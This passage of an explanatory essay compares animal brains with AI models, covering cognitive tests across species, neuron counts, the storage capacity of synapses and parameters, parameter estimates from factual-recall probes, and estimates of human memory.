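| Chimpanzee | 368.4 | 100% |
| Grey wolf | 127.1 | 77.3% |
| Rhesus macaque | 89.0 | 80.0% |
| Coyote | 85.2 | 95.0% |
| Capuchin monkey | 66.6 | 95.9% |
| Raven | 14.5 | 100% |
| New Caledonian crow | 7.3 | 92.0% |
| Jackdaw | 5.2 | 97.0% |
| Western scrub jay | 2.9 | 76.7% |

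Jackdaws did better than gorillas, whose brains are 94 times as large. Ravens matched chimpanzees, whose brains are about 25 times as large. Coyotes easily outscored wolves, close relatives with brains 50% larger. But among the ten bird species with results, brain volume still predicted the score. As with AI models, size was a better predictor within a family than between families.

The task is a limited measure of ability, because two species that both score 100 percent might differ greatly on a harder one. Experience also affects scores. Four of the bird species in MacLean's study improved over their ten trials, as if they were still learning what a transparent wall is, while the ravens, crows and jackdaws had known transparent objects since they were young. Some of the gap between those birds and the others may therefore come from experience rather than from their brains.

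*Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* shows that the crows' success extends beyond transparent tubes to a wider range of problems. Innovations Report's *Primate brain size does not predict their intelligence* describes a similar set of tests, in which researchers at the German Primate Center tested lemurs, which have relatively small brains, by the same methods as monkeys and great apes. The lemurs' overall abilities hardly differed from those of the others, which is hard to reconcile with Deaner's result unless the choice of tasks matters a great deal.

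### Which neurons should count?

Kabadayi and colleagues suggested that the number of neurons might explain the crows' scores better than brain volume. That same year, Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues counted neurons in parrots and songbirds, the group that includes crows. They found about twice as many neurons as in primate brains of the same mass, with a larger share in the forebrain than mammals have, according to *Bird brains*, a summary of this research.

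Dense packing narrows the gap in neuron count between crows and apes but doesn't close it. Olkowicz's team counted about 1.2 billion neurons in the part of a raven's forebrain that corresponds to the cortex, and about 0.5 billion in a jackdaw's. A gorilla has around 8 billion in its cortex. Jackdaws still did better than gorillas in the cylinder task, with about a sixteenth as many of these neurons.

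Parrots also have many forebrain neurons and do well on tasks that require waiting for a better reward, but *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* reports that they did much worse than crows on the cylinder task. Either the number of forebrain neurons fails to predict this skill, or the cylinder task measures it poorly. The second explanation would also weaken the evidence from MacLean's study.

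Elephants pose the opposite problem, since they have more neurons than people but are not obviously more capable. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant, three times the human figure of 86 billion. But 97.5 percent of them were in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement, among other things. If only the cortex is counted, people have more neurons than elephants, about 16 billion compared with 5.6 billion, even though the elephant's cortex has twice the volume.

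The long-finned pilot whale, a large dolphin, may have more neurons in its neocortex than people do. In *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014) estimated that it has over 37 billion, more than any other mammal studied. They used stereology, counting cells in samples of thin slices and scaling up.

*Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* (2025) disputes such figures. The team used a different method, the isotropic fractionator, which involves dissolving brain tissue into an even suspension and counting the cell nuclei in small samples. They had predicted only about 3 billion neurons for the pilot whale's cortex, based on counts in hoofed mammals, the whales' closest living relatives on land. They also note that the higher figures would contradict the hypothesis that the number of cortical neurons predicts cognitive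 ability. That conflict is a reason to seek better counts, but it isn't evidence that the lower ones are right.

Estimates for people also vary. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a review, lists three studies whose averages for the cortex range from 10.2 to 21 billion neurons. Estimates for the pilot whale differ more than twelvefold, with the lowest well below the human estimates and the highest well above them.

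#### Choosing the measure after the result

Another common measure is the encephalisation quotient, which is the mass of an animal's brain divided by the brain mass expected in a typical mammal of the same size. The usual formula for the expected brain mass in grams is 0.12 × P^0.667, where P is body mass in grams. For a 65-kilogram person, this gives 195 grams, so a brain of 1,350 grams has a quotient of 6.9. A 5,000-kilogram elephant with a 4.6-kilogram brain has a quotient of 1.3.

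This puts people far ahead of elephants, but it misorders other species. *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* gives the example of capuchins and gorillas, whose order by quotient is the reverse of their order by cognitive ability. Each measure can claim some successes, and each has exceptions:

| Measure | Ranking that fits | Ranking that doesn't |
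|---|---|---|
| Size of the whole brain | Most tests within primates | Elephants above people |
| Encephalisation quotient | People above elephants | Capuchins above gorillas |
| Neurons in the whole brain | People above other primates | Elephants above people |
| Neurons in the cortex | People above elephants | Pilot whales above people, if the high count is right |
| Neurons per gram | Crows above most birds | Parrots and songbirds above people |

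Someone who already believes that people are the most intelligent animals can choose a measure from this list that agrees. That agreement is weak evidence, because the belief helped to choose the measure. Deaner's remarks show how easily this happens. His results supported using brain size without correcting for body size, but he thought some correction was probably necessary, because otherwise elephants and whales should be more intelligent than people.

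Testing several measures also makes it more likely that one will correlate with ability by chance. If eight unrelated measures had nothing to do with ability, there would still be a 34 percent chance that at least one passed the usual 5 percent test of statistical significance. Measures of brain size are closely related, so the real risk is smaller. Correcting for body size creates another problem. *Whatever you want*, a study of inconsistent results in this field, reports that body size accounts for more than 90 percent of the variation in brain size among primates. Little variation remains after the correction, so small errors in the data can change which explanation appears to fit best.

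A fairer test is to choose one measure and then use it to predict the scores of untested species. Absolute brain volume did not predict the scores of ravens and jackdaws, and forebrain neuron counts did not predict parrots' scores on the cylinder task. Cortical neuron counts may still be a useful guide within groups such as primates. Wack (2026) proposes that rodents, primates, people and whales differ in how their brains generate and pass on feedback signals, so no single quantity could rank them all. This proposal is still theoretical, but it would explain why the exceptions usually appear in comparisons between distantly related groups.

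### A complete wiring diagram of a worm

These disputes over counting don't arise for the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons and a complete wiring diagram. But the diagram isn't enough to predict what a worm will do, even though it maps thousands of synapses. It shows where neurons connect but not how strongly, and often not whether a connection excites or inhibits the next cell. It also omits chemical signals that spread between neurons without synapses.

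In 2023 Francesco Randi, Andrew Leifer and colleagues at Princeton activated neurons in the worm *C. elegans* one at a time with light and recorded how the others responded. The responses often differed from predictions based on the worm's wiring, partly because neurons also send chemical signals outside their direct connections.

A worm's behaviour can also change while its neuron count stays the same. *C. elegans* eats bacteria, and after a harmful kind makes it ill, it learns to avoid that kind's smell. An inexperienced worm may crawl towards the same smell. Both worms have the same number of neurons and almost identical wiring, so you can't tell them apart by counting neurons.

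### Language models on the animal scale

A half-joking scale measures AI models in bees, counting one bee as a billion parameters. That figure comes from multiplying about 140,000 neurons in the parts of a honeybee's brain that deal with smell and memory by 7,000 synapses each, a number taken from the human brain. On this scale, GPT-3 matches a hedgehog or a quail, and PaLM matches a chinchilla. Nobody seems to have counted a chinchilla's synapses, so the PaLM comparison uses the estimate for rabbits, which are about the same size.

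The scale does not predict what models or animals can do. GPT-3 could translate French and write a passable essay, but it couldn't see, smell or move. A hedgehog can't do those language tasks, but it can cross rough ground in the dark, find beetles by smell and curl up when a predator approaches. PaLM could explain a joke but couldn't jump between ledges, as chinchillas do. A bee, with less than 1 percent of GPT-3's count, can fly several kilometres to a patch of flowers, find its way home and use a dance to show other bees where the flowers are.

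An index like Epoch AI's can't rank hedgehogs against language models, because it relies on overlap between the sets of tests taken, and the two have no tests in common. Adding 10 to the capability of every animal and to the difficulty of every animal test would leave all the predicted scores unchanged, so the data would fit equally well whether hedgehogs were rated far above or far below GPT-3.

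A shared task avoids this problem, at least for one skill. Both honeybees and image classifiers can learn to tell new kinds of picture apart from a few examples. In a typical experiment, a bee flies into a Y-shaped maze with a picture at the end of each arm and finds sugar water at the correct one. Bees can also learn a general rule this way. In 2001 Martin Giurfa and colleagues trained bees to choose whichever option matched a sample they had just met. The bees then applied the rule to new stimuli, even when the training had used smells and the test used colours.

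guicost, who found that bees needed fewer examples than classifiers but seemingly more compute, concluded that the results broadly supported Cotra's use of brains to estimate what AI requires, and took them as slight evidence that a transformative model could run on less compute than the human brain uses. On this task, then, similar amounts of compute did go with roughly similar ability, which is better evidence than a match between synapses and parameters.

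The comparison is still hard to interpret. Bees usually choose between two pictures, so guessing scores 50 percent, while a common test for classifiers has five options, so guessing scores 20 percent. The number of examples also leaves out the tens of thousands of labelled pictures a classifier has often trained on before the test, and the evolution that adapted the bee's visual system to finding flowers. The compute figures are uneven too, because a classifier only labels pictures, while the bee's brain also controls its flight.

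## Synapses and parameters: how much each can store

Synapses and parameters both store information and take part in computation, so people also compare brains with AI models by how many bits each could store. The brain could store much more, which makes it puzzling that language models recall so many more facts than any person. But the size of the brain's lead depends on how the bits are counted, and the count leaves out a great deal.

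The human cerebral cortex has about 1.5 × 10^14 synapses. If each can hold 4.7 bits, a figure from measurements in rats, the cortex can store about 7 × 10^14 bits, or 88 terabytes. The leading AI companies don't publish their models' parameter counts, but 5 trillion is a reasonable guess for the largest ones. At the common 8 bits per parameter, such a model takes up 4 × 10^13 bits, or 5 terabytes. On these estimates, the cortex can store about 18 times as much as the model.

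Comparing bits is more sensible than comparing state spaces, because adding a single bit to any memory doubles its state space, and a 5-terabyte disk doesn't become twice as useful when it gains one bit. Comparing state spaces makes the gap look far more dramatic. A synapse that holds 4.7 bits has 26 distinguishable strengths, so the cortex has 26^(1.5 × 10^14) possible configurations, a number with about 210 trillion digits. The model's number has about 12 trillion digits and would have to be raised to about the 18th power to match the brain's, although the brain holds only about 18 times as many bits.

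### How precisely the brain sets a synapse

Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015) calculated the figure of 4.7 bits in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*. They used electron microscope images to reconstruct every synapse in a block of rat hippocampus about 6 micrometres across. The hippocampus is a brain region involved in forming memories. Most of these synapses sit on spines, tiny bulbs that stick out from a dendrite. Bigger spines have stronger synapses, so the researchers used spine volume as a measure of strength.

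A wide range of synapse sizes can store little information if the brain sets each size only roughly. To measure the precision, Bartol and colleagues compared pairs of synapses that should be equally strong because the same axon, the fibre that carries a neuron's spikes, formed both on the same dendrite. Both synapses in such a pair have had the same history of activity, so any difference in size reflects the imprecision of the process. In 17 such pairs from three rats, the typical variation within a pair was only about 8 percent of the average volume. When an axon contacted two different dendrites, the sizes matched no better than those of spines chosen at random.

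The largest spines had about 60 times the volume of the smallest. Bartol and colleagues divided this range into sizes that an ideal observer could tell from their neighbours 69 percent of the time, which makes each size about 17 percent larger than the one below it. About 26 sizes cover the range, which gives 4.7 bits, the base-2 logarithm of 26. A stricter standard of 76 percent gives 23 sizes and 4.5 bits. Halving the number of sizes would lower the estimate by only one bit, so the exact number matters little.

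Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024), in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, analysed the same rat data with a method that sorts spines into sizes that don't overlap. They found 24 sizes, which would hold 4.59 bits if all were equally common. Some sizes are more common than others, so a spine's size is partly predictable, and the measured information is lower, at 4.1 bits. The precision estimate came from only ten pairs of spines, and the number of sizes has a standard error of more than five.

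Other methods give lower estimates. *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal* reports 1.9 to 3.4 bits per spine across several mammalian brains, and 2.7 to 2.8 bits for spine volume in the rat hippocampus. It attributes the difference from Bartol's figure to how each method estimates information. The total of 88 terabytes also assumes that synapses throughout the human cortex are like those in a tiny piece of a rat's hippocampus.

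### Wiring, pruning and noise

Where a synapse connects is information separate from its strength, so one commentator credited each synapse with 50 bits. Of these, 16 were for its strength, the same as for a GPT-3 parameter, and 34 were for identifying the neuron it reaches, because picking one neuron out of 20 billion takes about 34 bits. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* similarly takes the logarithm of the number of possible strengths and of the number of possible targets. It treats the results as upper bounds that only an ideal observer with direct access to every synapse could reach.

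Allowing 34 bits per synapse to identify its target neuron is too generous. With 1.5 × 10^14 synapses and 20 billion neurons, each neuron has about 7,500 connections. Their order doesn't matter, but the 34-bit figure counts each ordering as different wiring. Correcting for this reduces the figure to about 23 bits per synapse. An axon also can't reach every neuron in the cortex. If a neuron chose its 7,500 partners from a million neighbours, identifying them would take about 8.5 bits per synapse. Adding Bartol's 4.7 bits would bring the total to 13.2.

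The brain also prunes synapses it doesn't use, so a missing connection carries information. The 8.5-bit figure already includes this, since choosing 7,500 partners from a million means rejecting the other 992,500. In most layers of a standard language model, every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, so the pattern of connections stores nothing.

The table shows how much these conventions matter. Every row has the same number of synapses, and every ratio uses a model with 5 trillion parameters.

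| Bits per synapse | Brain's total (terabytes) | Ratio at 4 bits per parameter | Ratio at 8 bits | Ratio at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 (low estimate from spine size) | 36 | 14 | 7 | 4 |
| 4.7 (Bartol and colleagues) | 88 | 35 | 18 | 9 |
| 13.2 (strength and local wiring) | 250 | 99 | 50 | 25 |
| 50 (the commentator's figure) | 940 | 375 | 188 | 94 |

For the same brain and model, the brain's advantage ranges from about 4-fold to 375-fold depending on how storage is counted. The higher ratios also count wiring that may hold no knowledge. The human genome, at 750 megabytes, is too small to specify 250 terabytes of connections. The rest of that information must come from experience or from chance as the brain grows, and the part that comes from chance raises the bit count without adding knowledge.

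A full description of the brain's synapses would take up still more space. *On human nanoscale synaptome* (Nowinski, 2024) describes three levels of detail for such a record. The simplest lists which neurons and branches each synapse joins, the next adds its position, and the most detailed adds the size of its two ends. Recording a synapse's coordinates takes up storage, but the brain doesn't necessarily use those coordinates to store memories.

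Duplication between synapses lowers the brain's total storage. Bartol's matched pairs are evidence of precision, but they also show that two synapses can store nearly the same value, so a pair holds closer to 4.7 bits than to 9.4. These pairs were uncommon in the block of tissue, but the block was far too small to contain a whole neuron. Some large cells in the cortex make four to eight connections with the same partner, and Bartol and colleagues couldn't tell whether contacts on different branches match as closely.

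Synapses are also unreliable: a spike often fails to release any chemicals, so one spike isn't enough to determine a synapse's strength. Bartol and colleagues calculated that a synapse that responds to one spike in ten would have to average over about 1,300 spikes to reach the precision they observed. At one spike a second, that takes about 22 minutes.

A synapse with more possible strengths may not store much more. Barrett and van Rossum (2008), in *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses*, studied synapses that keep learning, so new memories overwrite old ones. They found that synapses with a limited number of possible strengths don't necessarily store less than synapses whose strength can take any value.

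### How many bits a parameter really stores

The 8 bits per parameter in the main comparison are only the space each number takes up in a file. To measure how much of that space a network uses, researchers train it on information it can't work out and so has to store.

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) generated biographies of up to 20 million imaginary people. They chose each person's birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer at random, so a model couldn't infer one from another. They also varied the sentences that presented the facts, so that memorising the wording would not be enough. With a million people, each biography contains about 55 bits, including the name.

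Models of many sizes and shapes stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter when each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training. At that rate, a million biographies would need about 27 million parameters. A model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined.

The capacity depended on training as well as size. With only 100 exposures to each fact, it fell to 1 bit per parameter. When seven-eighths of the training text was useless, the model stored a twentieth as much from the same number of exposures. Adding a marker to the start of every useful passage, much as a web address identifies a reliable site, reduced that loss to a factor of two.

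Converting trained models to 8 bits per parameter lost no knowledge, but converting them to 4 bits cut their knowledge capacity by about two-thirds, from 2 bits per parameter to 0.7. The 4-bit column in the table gives the correct file sizes, but a model converted to 4 bits may not keep everything it knew.

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured capacity by compression. They trained models on random strings, which have no pattern to learn. Suppose a string takes 100 bits to record, but only 30 if the computer can consult the trained model. The model must have stored the other 70. Morris and colleagues added up these savings over the whole dataset, then repeated the experiment with more data until the total stopped growing.

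The amount stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Using 32 bits for each parameter instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits, so most of the extra precision went unused. This is another reason to doubt comparisons that assume each parameter stores a full 16 bits.

Real text is harder to study, because a model can predict much of it without having memorised it. A model that answers a sum correctly may have seen that sum before or may have learned to add. Morris and colleagues separated the two with a larger reference model trained on much more text. They attributed whatever the reference model could predict to general patterns, and counted only the additional compression from the smaller model as memorisation.

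Given more text, the smaller models memorised more of it until they were full. Beyond that point, the models memorised less about individual passages and learned more general patterns. Leading models are far past this point. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can hold about 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues cite a model of this size trained on 15 trillion tokens of text, which took up about 7 terabytes, roughly 2,000 times as much.

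The figure of 3.6 bits depends heavily on the details of the experiment. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated the random-data test on small transformers and found about 0.8 bits per parameter. That is how much those models stored in that set-up, not the most that any training method could achieve.

At these measured capacities, a model with 5 trillion parameters holds 10^13 bits at 2 bits per parameter, or 1.8 × 10^13 at 3.6. The cortex's estimated capacity is then 70 or 39 times as large, instead of 18. However, this compares what networks actually stored with what synapses might be able to store. Nobody has measured a human brain's capacity by filling it with random data, and memory tests measure only what people can retrieve.

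### Estimating a model's size from what it knows

If parameters limit how many facts a model can store, the number of obscure factual questions it answers correctly should indicate how many parameters it has. Li (2026) used this idea in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* to estimate the parameter counts of models whose developers keep them secret. The test has 1,400 questions at seven levels of difficulty, from easy ones, such as what the capital of Norway is, to the hardest, such as what body of water the Bolshaya Khopa, a river in northern Russia, flows into.

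Li used six models of increasing ability to set the levels, from one with 0.5 billion parameters to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A question belongs to the third level, for example, if the third model can answer it but the second can't. The hardest level contains questions that none of the six can answer.

The first version, from April 2026, fitted a line to the scores of 89 open-weight models whose sizes are public. Extending that line to GPT-5.5, one of OpenAI's leading models at the time, gave an estimate of 9.7 trillion parameters. The estimate spread quickly on social media, and two outside researchers reran the code to check it.

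They found a serious problem with the scoring. Models lost a point for each wrong answer, so small models that guessed wildly should have scored below zero on the hard levels. According to the paper, these negative scores counted, but the code rounded them up to zero. The rounding made small models look better than they were and flattened the fitted line. On a flatter line, each extra point of accuracy corresponds to a larger increase in size, so the size estimates for the best models were much too high.

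The two researchers also flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong. Some asked about a computer scientist who shared a name with another. A question about the highest peak in Bangladesh had an answer that newer surveys had overturned. Correcting both problems reduced the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion parameters, with a 90 percent interval from 0.26 to 8.3 trillion. The researchers warned against taking 1.5 trillion as the model's true size, because the method was so sensitive to choices like these.

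Li revised the paper in response and thanked them for the check. The new version doesn't penalise wrong answers, which removes the question of rounding, and leaves out 89 faulty questions. It uses 93 open-weight models, with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, and fits this line:

accuracy = 0.242 + 0.159 × log10(N)

GPT-5.5 scored 82.6 percent, so log10(N) is (0.826 − 0.242) / 0.159 = 3.67, where N is the number of parameters in billions. That gives about 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90 percent interval of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. The interval includes the original estimate of 9.7 trillion, and the critics' figure lies at its lower edge.

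The interval is wide because a small change in accuracy produces a large change in the estimated size. One extra percentage point raises the estimate by about 16 percent, and five points double it. The line is also fitted to very few open models above a trillion parameters. The table lists some of the revised estimates.

| Model | Accuracy | Estimated parameters (trillions) | 90% interval (trillions) |
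|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82.6% | 4.7 | 1.5–15.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.5% | 3.5 | 1.1–11.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5% | 3.0 | 0.9–9.6 |
| o3 | 76.9% | 2.1 | 0.7–6.7 |
| Grok 4 | 76.6% | 2.0 | 0.6–6.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 0.24 | 0.07–0.75 |

The low figure for Claude Opus 4.8 is probably due more to declined questions than to the model's size. The test marks "I don't know" as wrong, and recent Claude models often decline to answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined 15 percent of the questions at the fifth level and scored 72.6 percent overall, while its successor, Sonnet 4, declined 85 percent of them and scored 51.1 percent. Sonnet 4 is unlikely to have lost that much knowledge. For models like these, Li treats the estimate as a lower limit.

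Two older OpenAI models provide a rough check on the fitted line. It gives about 620 billion parameters for GPT-4 and 390 billion for GPT-4o, compared with the outside estimates given earlier of 1.8 trillion and 200 billion. Both sets of figures have GPT-4 as the larger model, and they differ by no more than about a factor of three, which is the accuracy claimed for the method. But the line makes GPT-4 only 1.6 times the size of GPT-4o, while the outside estimates make it nine times the size.

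The assumption of 5 trillion parameters in the brain comparison is therefore uncertain. Across the interval for GPT-5.5, still at 8 bits per parameter, the cortex could store anywhere from 6 to 59 times as much as the model.

### Size predicts recall of rare facts

The method is too coarse to measure a particular model, but across the 93 open models, the logarithm of the parameter count accounts for 91 percent of the variation in accuracy. Each tenfold increase in size adds about 16 percentage points. For this ability, parameter count ranks models very well, even those from different companies.

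The total number of parameters is the relevant count for storage. Among 41 mixture-of-experts models, total parameters explained 67 percent of the variation in recall, while active parameters explained only 41 percent. The outside critics pointed out that this exaggerates the difference, because most of the models have similar numbers of active parameters. Still, the result fits a controlled experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li, in which an ordinary model stored only 1.3 times as much per parameter as a model with 32 experts that used just 8.8 percent of its parameters at a time.

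Newer models are no better than older ones at fitting facts into a given number of parameters. Li compared 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. Among models of equal size, accuracy rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, too little to distinguish from zero. The critics tested this result in several ways, and it held up each time.

Reasoning has improved much faster than recall of obscure facts. Among models of the same size, scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rose by about 2 points a month. Parameter count explained 52 percent of the variation in GPQA scores, compared with 90 percent for obscure facts in the same 30 models. Developers have found ways to fit more reasoning skill into small models, but they haven't found a way to fit in more obscure facts.

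Li explains this in terms of compression. A model that learns to add doesn't need to store the answer to every sum, so a better training method can replace many memorised examples with one procedure. But a model can't calculate the year a small museum opened, so it has to store it. If the year could be any of about 500, that takes about 9 bits, whatever the model's design.

Extended reasoning improved this kind of recall by an average of only 2.3 points across 30 models tested with and without it. The benefit was largest on moderately difficult questions and disappeared on the hardest ones. We would expect this pattern if reasoning helps a model retrieve facts it has stored but can't supply missing ones.

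Which facts a model stores depends on how often its training text states them, not on the model's size. Thousands of web pages may mention a famous bridge, but few give the year it opened. For the most prominent places and institutions in the test, models got the name right 73 percent of the time and the founding or opening year only 47 percent. Models also identified computer scientists known for popular software much more easily than others with similar numbers of citations. A larger model can remember rarer facts, but only if they appear in its training text often enough.

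### The argument for 10^15 parameters

If the brain's storage mattered for general ability, current models would be much too small. *Physical Foundation Models* uses a counting argument from biology to suggest that human-level intelligence may need 10^15 parameters or far more, and it puts today's largest models at about 10^12. The paper cautions that nobody knows whether future AI will need such large models, and it uses the argument mainly to motivate new hardware. At 8 bits per parameter, a model with 10^18 parameters would take up an exabyte, and reading it once at a terabit per second would take about 90 days.

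Storing the cortex's 7 × 10^14 bits would take 3.5 × 10^14 parameters at 2 bits each, or 2 × 10^14 at 3.6 bits each. At the commentator's 50 bits per synapse, the cortex would need 2 to 4 × 10^15 parameters. If wiring counts, 10^15 is therefore a fair estimate of the number of parameters needed to hold as many bits as a human brain could.

The argument's higher figures, 10^18 parameters and above, depend on neurons being very complicated. Beniaguev and colleagues' network uses 10 million parameters to model one neuron, so 10^11 neurons would take 10^18. Spieler and colleagues' smallest version uses 8,000, which would reduce the total to 8 × 10^14. Even that may be too many, because neurons of the same type could share one set of parameters and differ only in their synapses.

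Many tasks, including programming and factual recall, don't depend on using all of the brain's storage, so a model can match people at them with less. DeepSeek's V3 writes working programs with 671 billion parameters, about 1/1,500 of the 10^15 that would match the brain. GPT-5.5 has only about 1/66 of that number, even at the top of the interval for its parameter count. These models do work that would take a skilled person hours, and they can recall more facts than any person.

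A defender of the argument can reply that no model yet does everything a person can, and that the missing abilities may need the parameters that models still lack. The storage figures don't rule this out. But those abilities would have to depend on size the way recall of obscure facts does, improving little with better training. On the reasoning tests that Li examined, newer models keep scoring higher without getting bigger, so the number of parameters needed to reach a given score is falling.

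## Stored information and memory that can be used

The synapse estimates imply that the human cortex can store about 88 terabytes. Psychologists estimate usable memory by testing what people can recall or recognise, and their estimates are at least tens of thousands of times smaller. AI models have a similar gap between what they store and what they can use. A model can hold a fact word for word in its parameters and still fail to answer a simple question about it.

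### How much people can show they remember

In 1986 Thomas Landauer, a psychologist at Bell Communications Research, estimated human memory from test results rather than synapse counts. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) describes his method. Landauer treated memory as a telephone line that carries information from the past to the future, and compared what went in with what came out. He collected experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words and music, then took a test minutes or days later. Many of the tests were multiple-choice, so even a vague memory could raise the score. To allow for guessing, he often compared these scores with those of people who had never seen the material. He then divided the information retained by the time spent learning it.

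The result was about 2 bits a second for every kind of material. Over a lifetime this comes to somewhat more than 10^9 bits, or a few hundred megabytes. Merkle concluded that a machine with human abilities might need little more hardware than people already had in 1988, if they knew how to organise it. A modern phone has hundreds of times as much storage, but no program of a few hundred megabytes can do everything a person can. Either the estimate leaves out much of the information that human abilities require, or nobody has found the right way to organise that little information.

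Landauer's figure leaves out skills such as riding a bicycle, and he didn't claim that it measured everything. He titled his 1988 reply to a critic *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities*.

#### Thousands of pictures

Picture tests come closest to filling a person's memory. *Learning 10,000 Pictures* (Standing, 1973) tested five students who had seen 10,000 photographs over five days, for five seconds each. In each trial, they saw one old and one new photograph and chose the more familiar one. They made an average of 27.2 errors in 160 trials, so 83 percent of their answers were right. A guess is right half the time, so 27.2 errors imply about as many lucky guesses. Subtracting both leaves 105.6 trials, or 66 percent, which suggests that the students remembered about 6,600 of the 10,000 pictures.

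Standing found no sign of an upper limit on how many pictures people can remember. Each time the number of ordinary photographs shown rose tenfold, the number people remembered rose about 8.5-fold. The students saw all the pictures without reaching a limit, so an estimate based on such a test is a lower bound.

His pairs usually showed quite different scenes, so people might have been able to choose correctly by remembering only "a wedding". Brady, Konkle and colleagues (2008) made the test harder in *Visual long-term memory has a massive storage capacity for object details*. They showed 14 people 2,500 objects for three seconds each. The new picture in each test pair showed an unrelated object, another object of the same kind, or the same object in a different position or state. People chose correctly 92, 88 and 87 percent of the time, respectively.

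Brady and colleagues converted such scores into bits using a model of Landauer's, in which each picture gets a random code. A new picture causes confusion only if its code matches one already in use. Codes of 13.8 bits allow about 14,300 possibilities, of which at most 2,500 are taken, so a new picture matches an old one about 16 percent of the time. When that happens, people guess and are wrong half the time, which gives about 92 percent correct overall. Telling similar objects apart and noticing changes in position each required another 2 bits, for a total of 17.8.

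That comes to about 44,500 bits for the whole set, or 6 bits per second of viewing. The total is less than 6 kilobytes, far smaller than the picture files. But the codes only identify the pictures and contain none of their visual detail. Brady and colleagues point out that remembering 80 of 100 landscapes would give the same number of bits as remembering 80 of 100 coloured letters. The amount of visual detail in memory could be much larger, but nobody can calculate it without knowing how the brain encodes a picture.

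#### The size of a language

Language is a large body of knowledge that nearly everyone has. In *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, Mollica and Piantadosi (2019) estimated its size from the number of possibilities a learner must rule out. A three-word sentence, for example, can be grouped in two ways, as in "Bill [met John]" and "[Jill's sister] cried", so knowing the right grouping takes one bit. They applied this method to 111 textbook sentences chosen to cover the main structures of English, and estimated that the whole of grammar takes only 697 bits.

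Word meanings account for nearly all of the total. Mollica and Piantadosi assumed that an adult knows 40,000 words and idioms, and that a meaning is a small region in a space with 300 dimensions. Learning a meaning takes about one bit per dimension, which gives 12 million bits. Adding the sounds of words and a rough sense of how common each one is brings their best guess to 12.5 million bits, or about 1.6 megabytes.

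The estimate ranges from 0.8 million to 41 million bits, mostly because nobody knows how to measure the information in a meaning. It also leaves out tone of voice, accents and which words usually go together, but it would have to be more than 10 million times too low to match the cortex's storage capacity. At the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured, the information would fit into a network with about 6 million parameters. Researchers have trained networks of roughly that size to write simple children's stories, but none writes like an educated adult. A description of what a learner ends up knowing can be much smaller than the system needed to learn and use it.

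### Ten bits a second

The speed at which information can enter a person's memory also limits the estimate. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) collected measurements from many activities and found that people work at about 10 bits a second. An advanced typist, for instance, types 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits a second.

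The rate counts only differences that change the outcome of the task. As *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains, pressing a different key counts, but pressing the same key slightly harder doesn't.

Memory contests give similar figures. In one event, competitors study a shuffled pack of cards and later reproduce the order. A pack has about 2^226 possible orders, and a world-record holder memorised one in 12.74 seconds, which is about 18 bits a second. The record for memorising random binary digits is 5 bits a second. People process information faster in some activities, such as recognising objects at 30 to 50 bits a second, but only briefly or without having to remember the result.

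A person who is awake for 16 hours a day has about 4 × 10^8 waking seconds in 19 years. At 10 bits a second, the total is 4 × 10^9 bits, or half a gigabyte. Zheng and Meister more generously assumed that a person learns at that rate day and night for 100 years, and still got less than 4 gigabytes.

| Estimate | Bits | Storage | Share of the cortex's 88 terabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of a language (Mollica and Piantadosi) | 1.25 × 10^7 | 1.6 megabytes | 1/56,000,000 |
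| A lifetime at about 2 bits a second (Landauer) | Over 10^9 | Over 125 megabytes | About 1/700,000 |
| 19 years awake at 10 bits a second | 4 × 10^9 | 0.5 gigabytes | 1/176,000 |
| 100 years without sleep at 10 bits a second (Zheng and Meister) | 3 × 10^10 | Just under 4 gigabytes | About 1/22,000 |

By this measure, people acquire knowledge slowly. Learning the 12.5 million bits of a language over 18 years means learning about 1,900 bits a day, which would take a little over three minutes at 10 bits a second. But 10 bits a second is close to the fastest that memory champions can memorise, and most people forget most of what they see, so even half a gigabyte is probably too high an estimate of the facts a person could deliberately recall.

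### What the rest of the storage may be for

Some of the difference must come from abilities that memory tests don't measure. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist quoted by The New York Times (2024), objected that the figure of 10 bits a second leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. Including them would give "a vastly higher bit rate", he said, though he found the argument convincing for conscious tasks and memories. People learn to walk and catch a ball through years of practice, but can't report most of the information they stored in the process.

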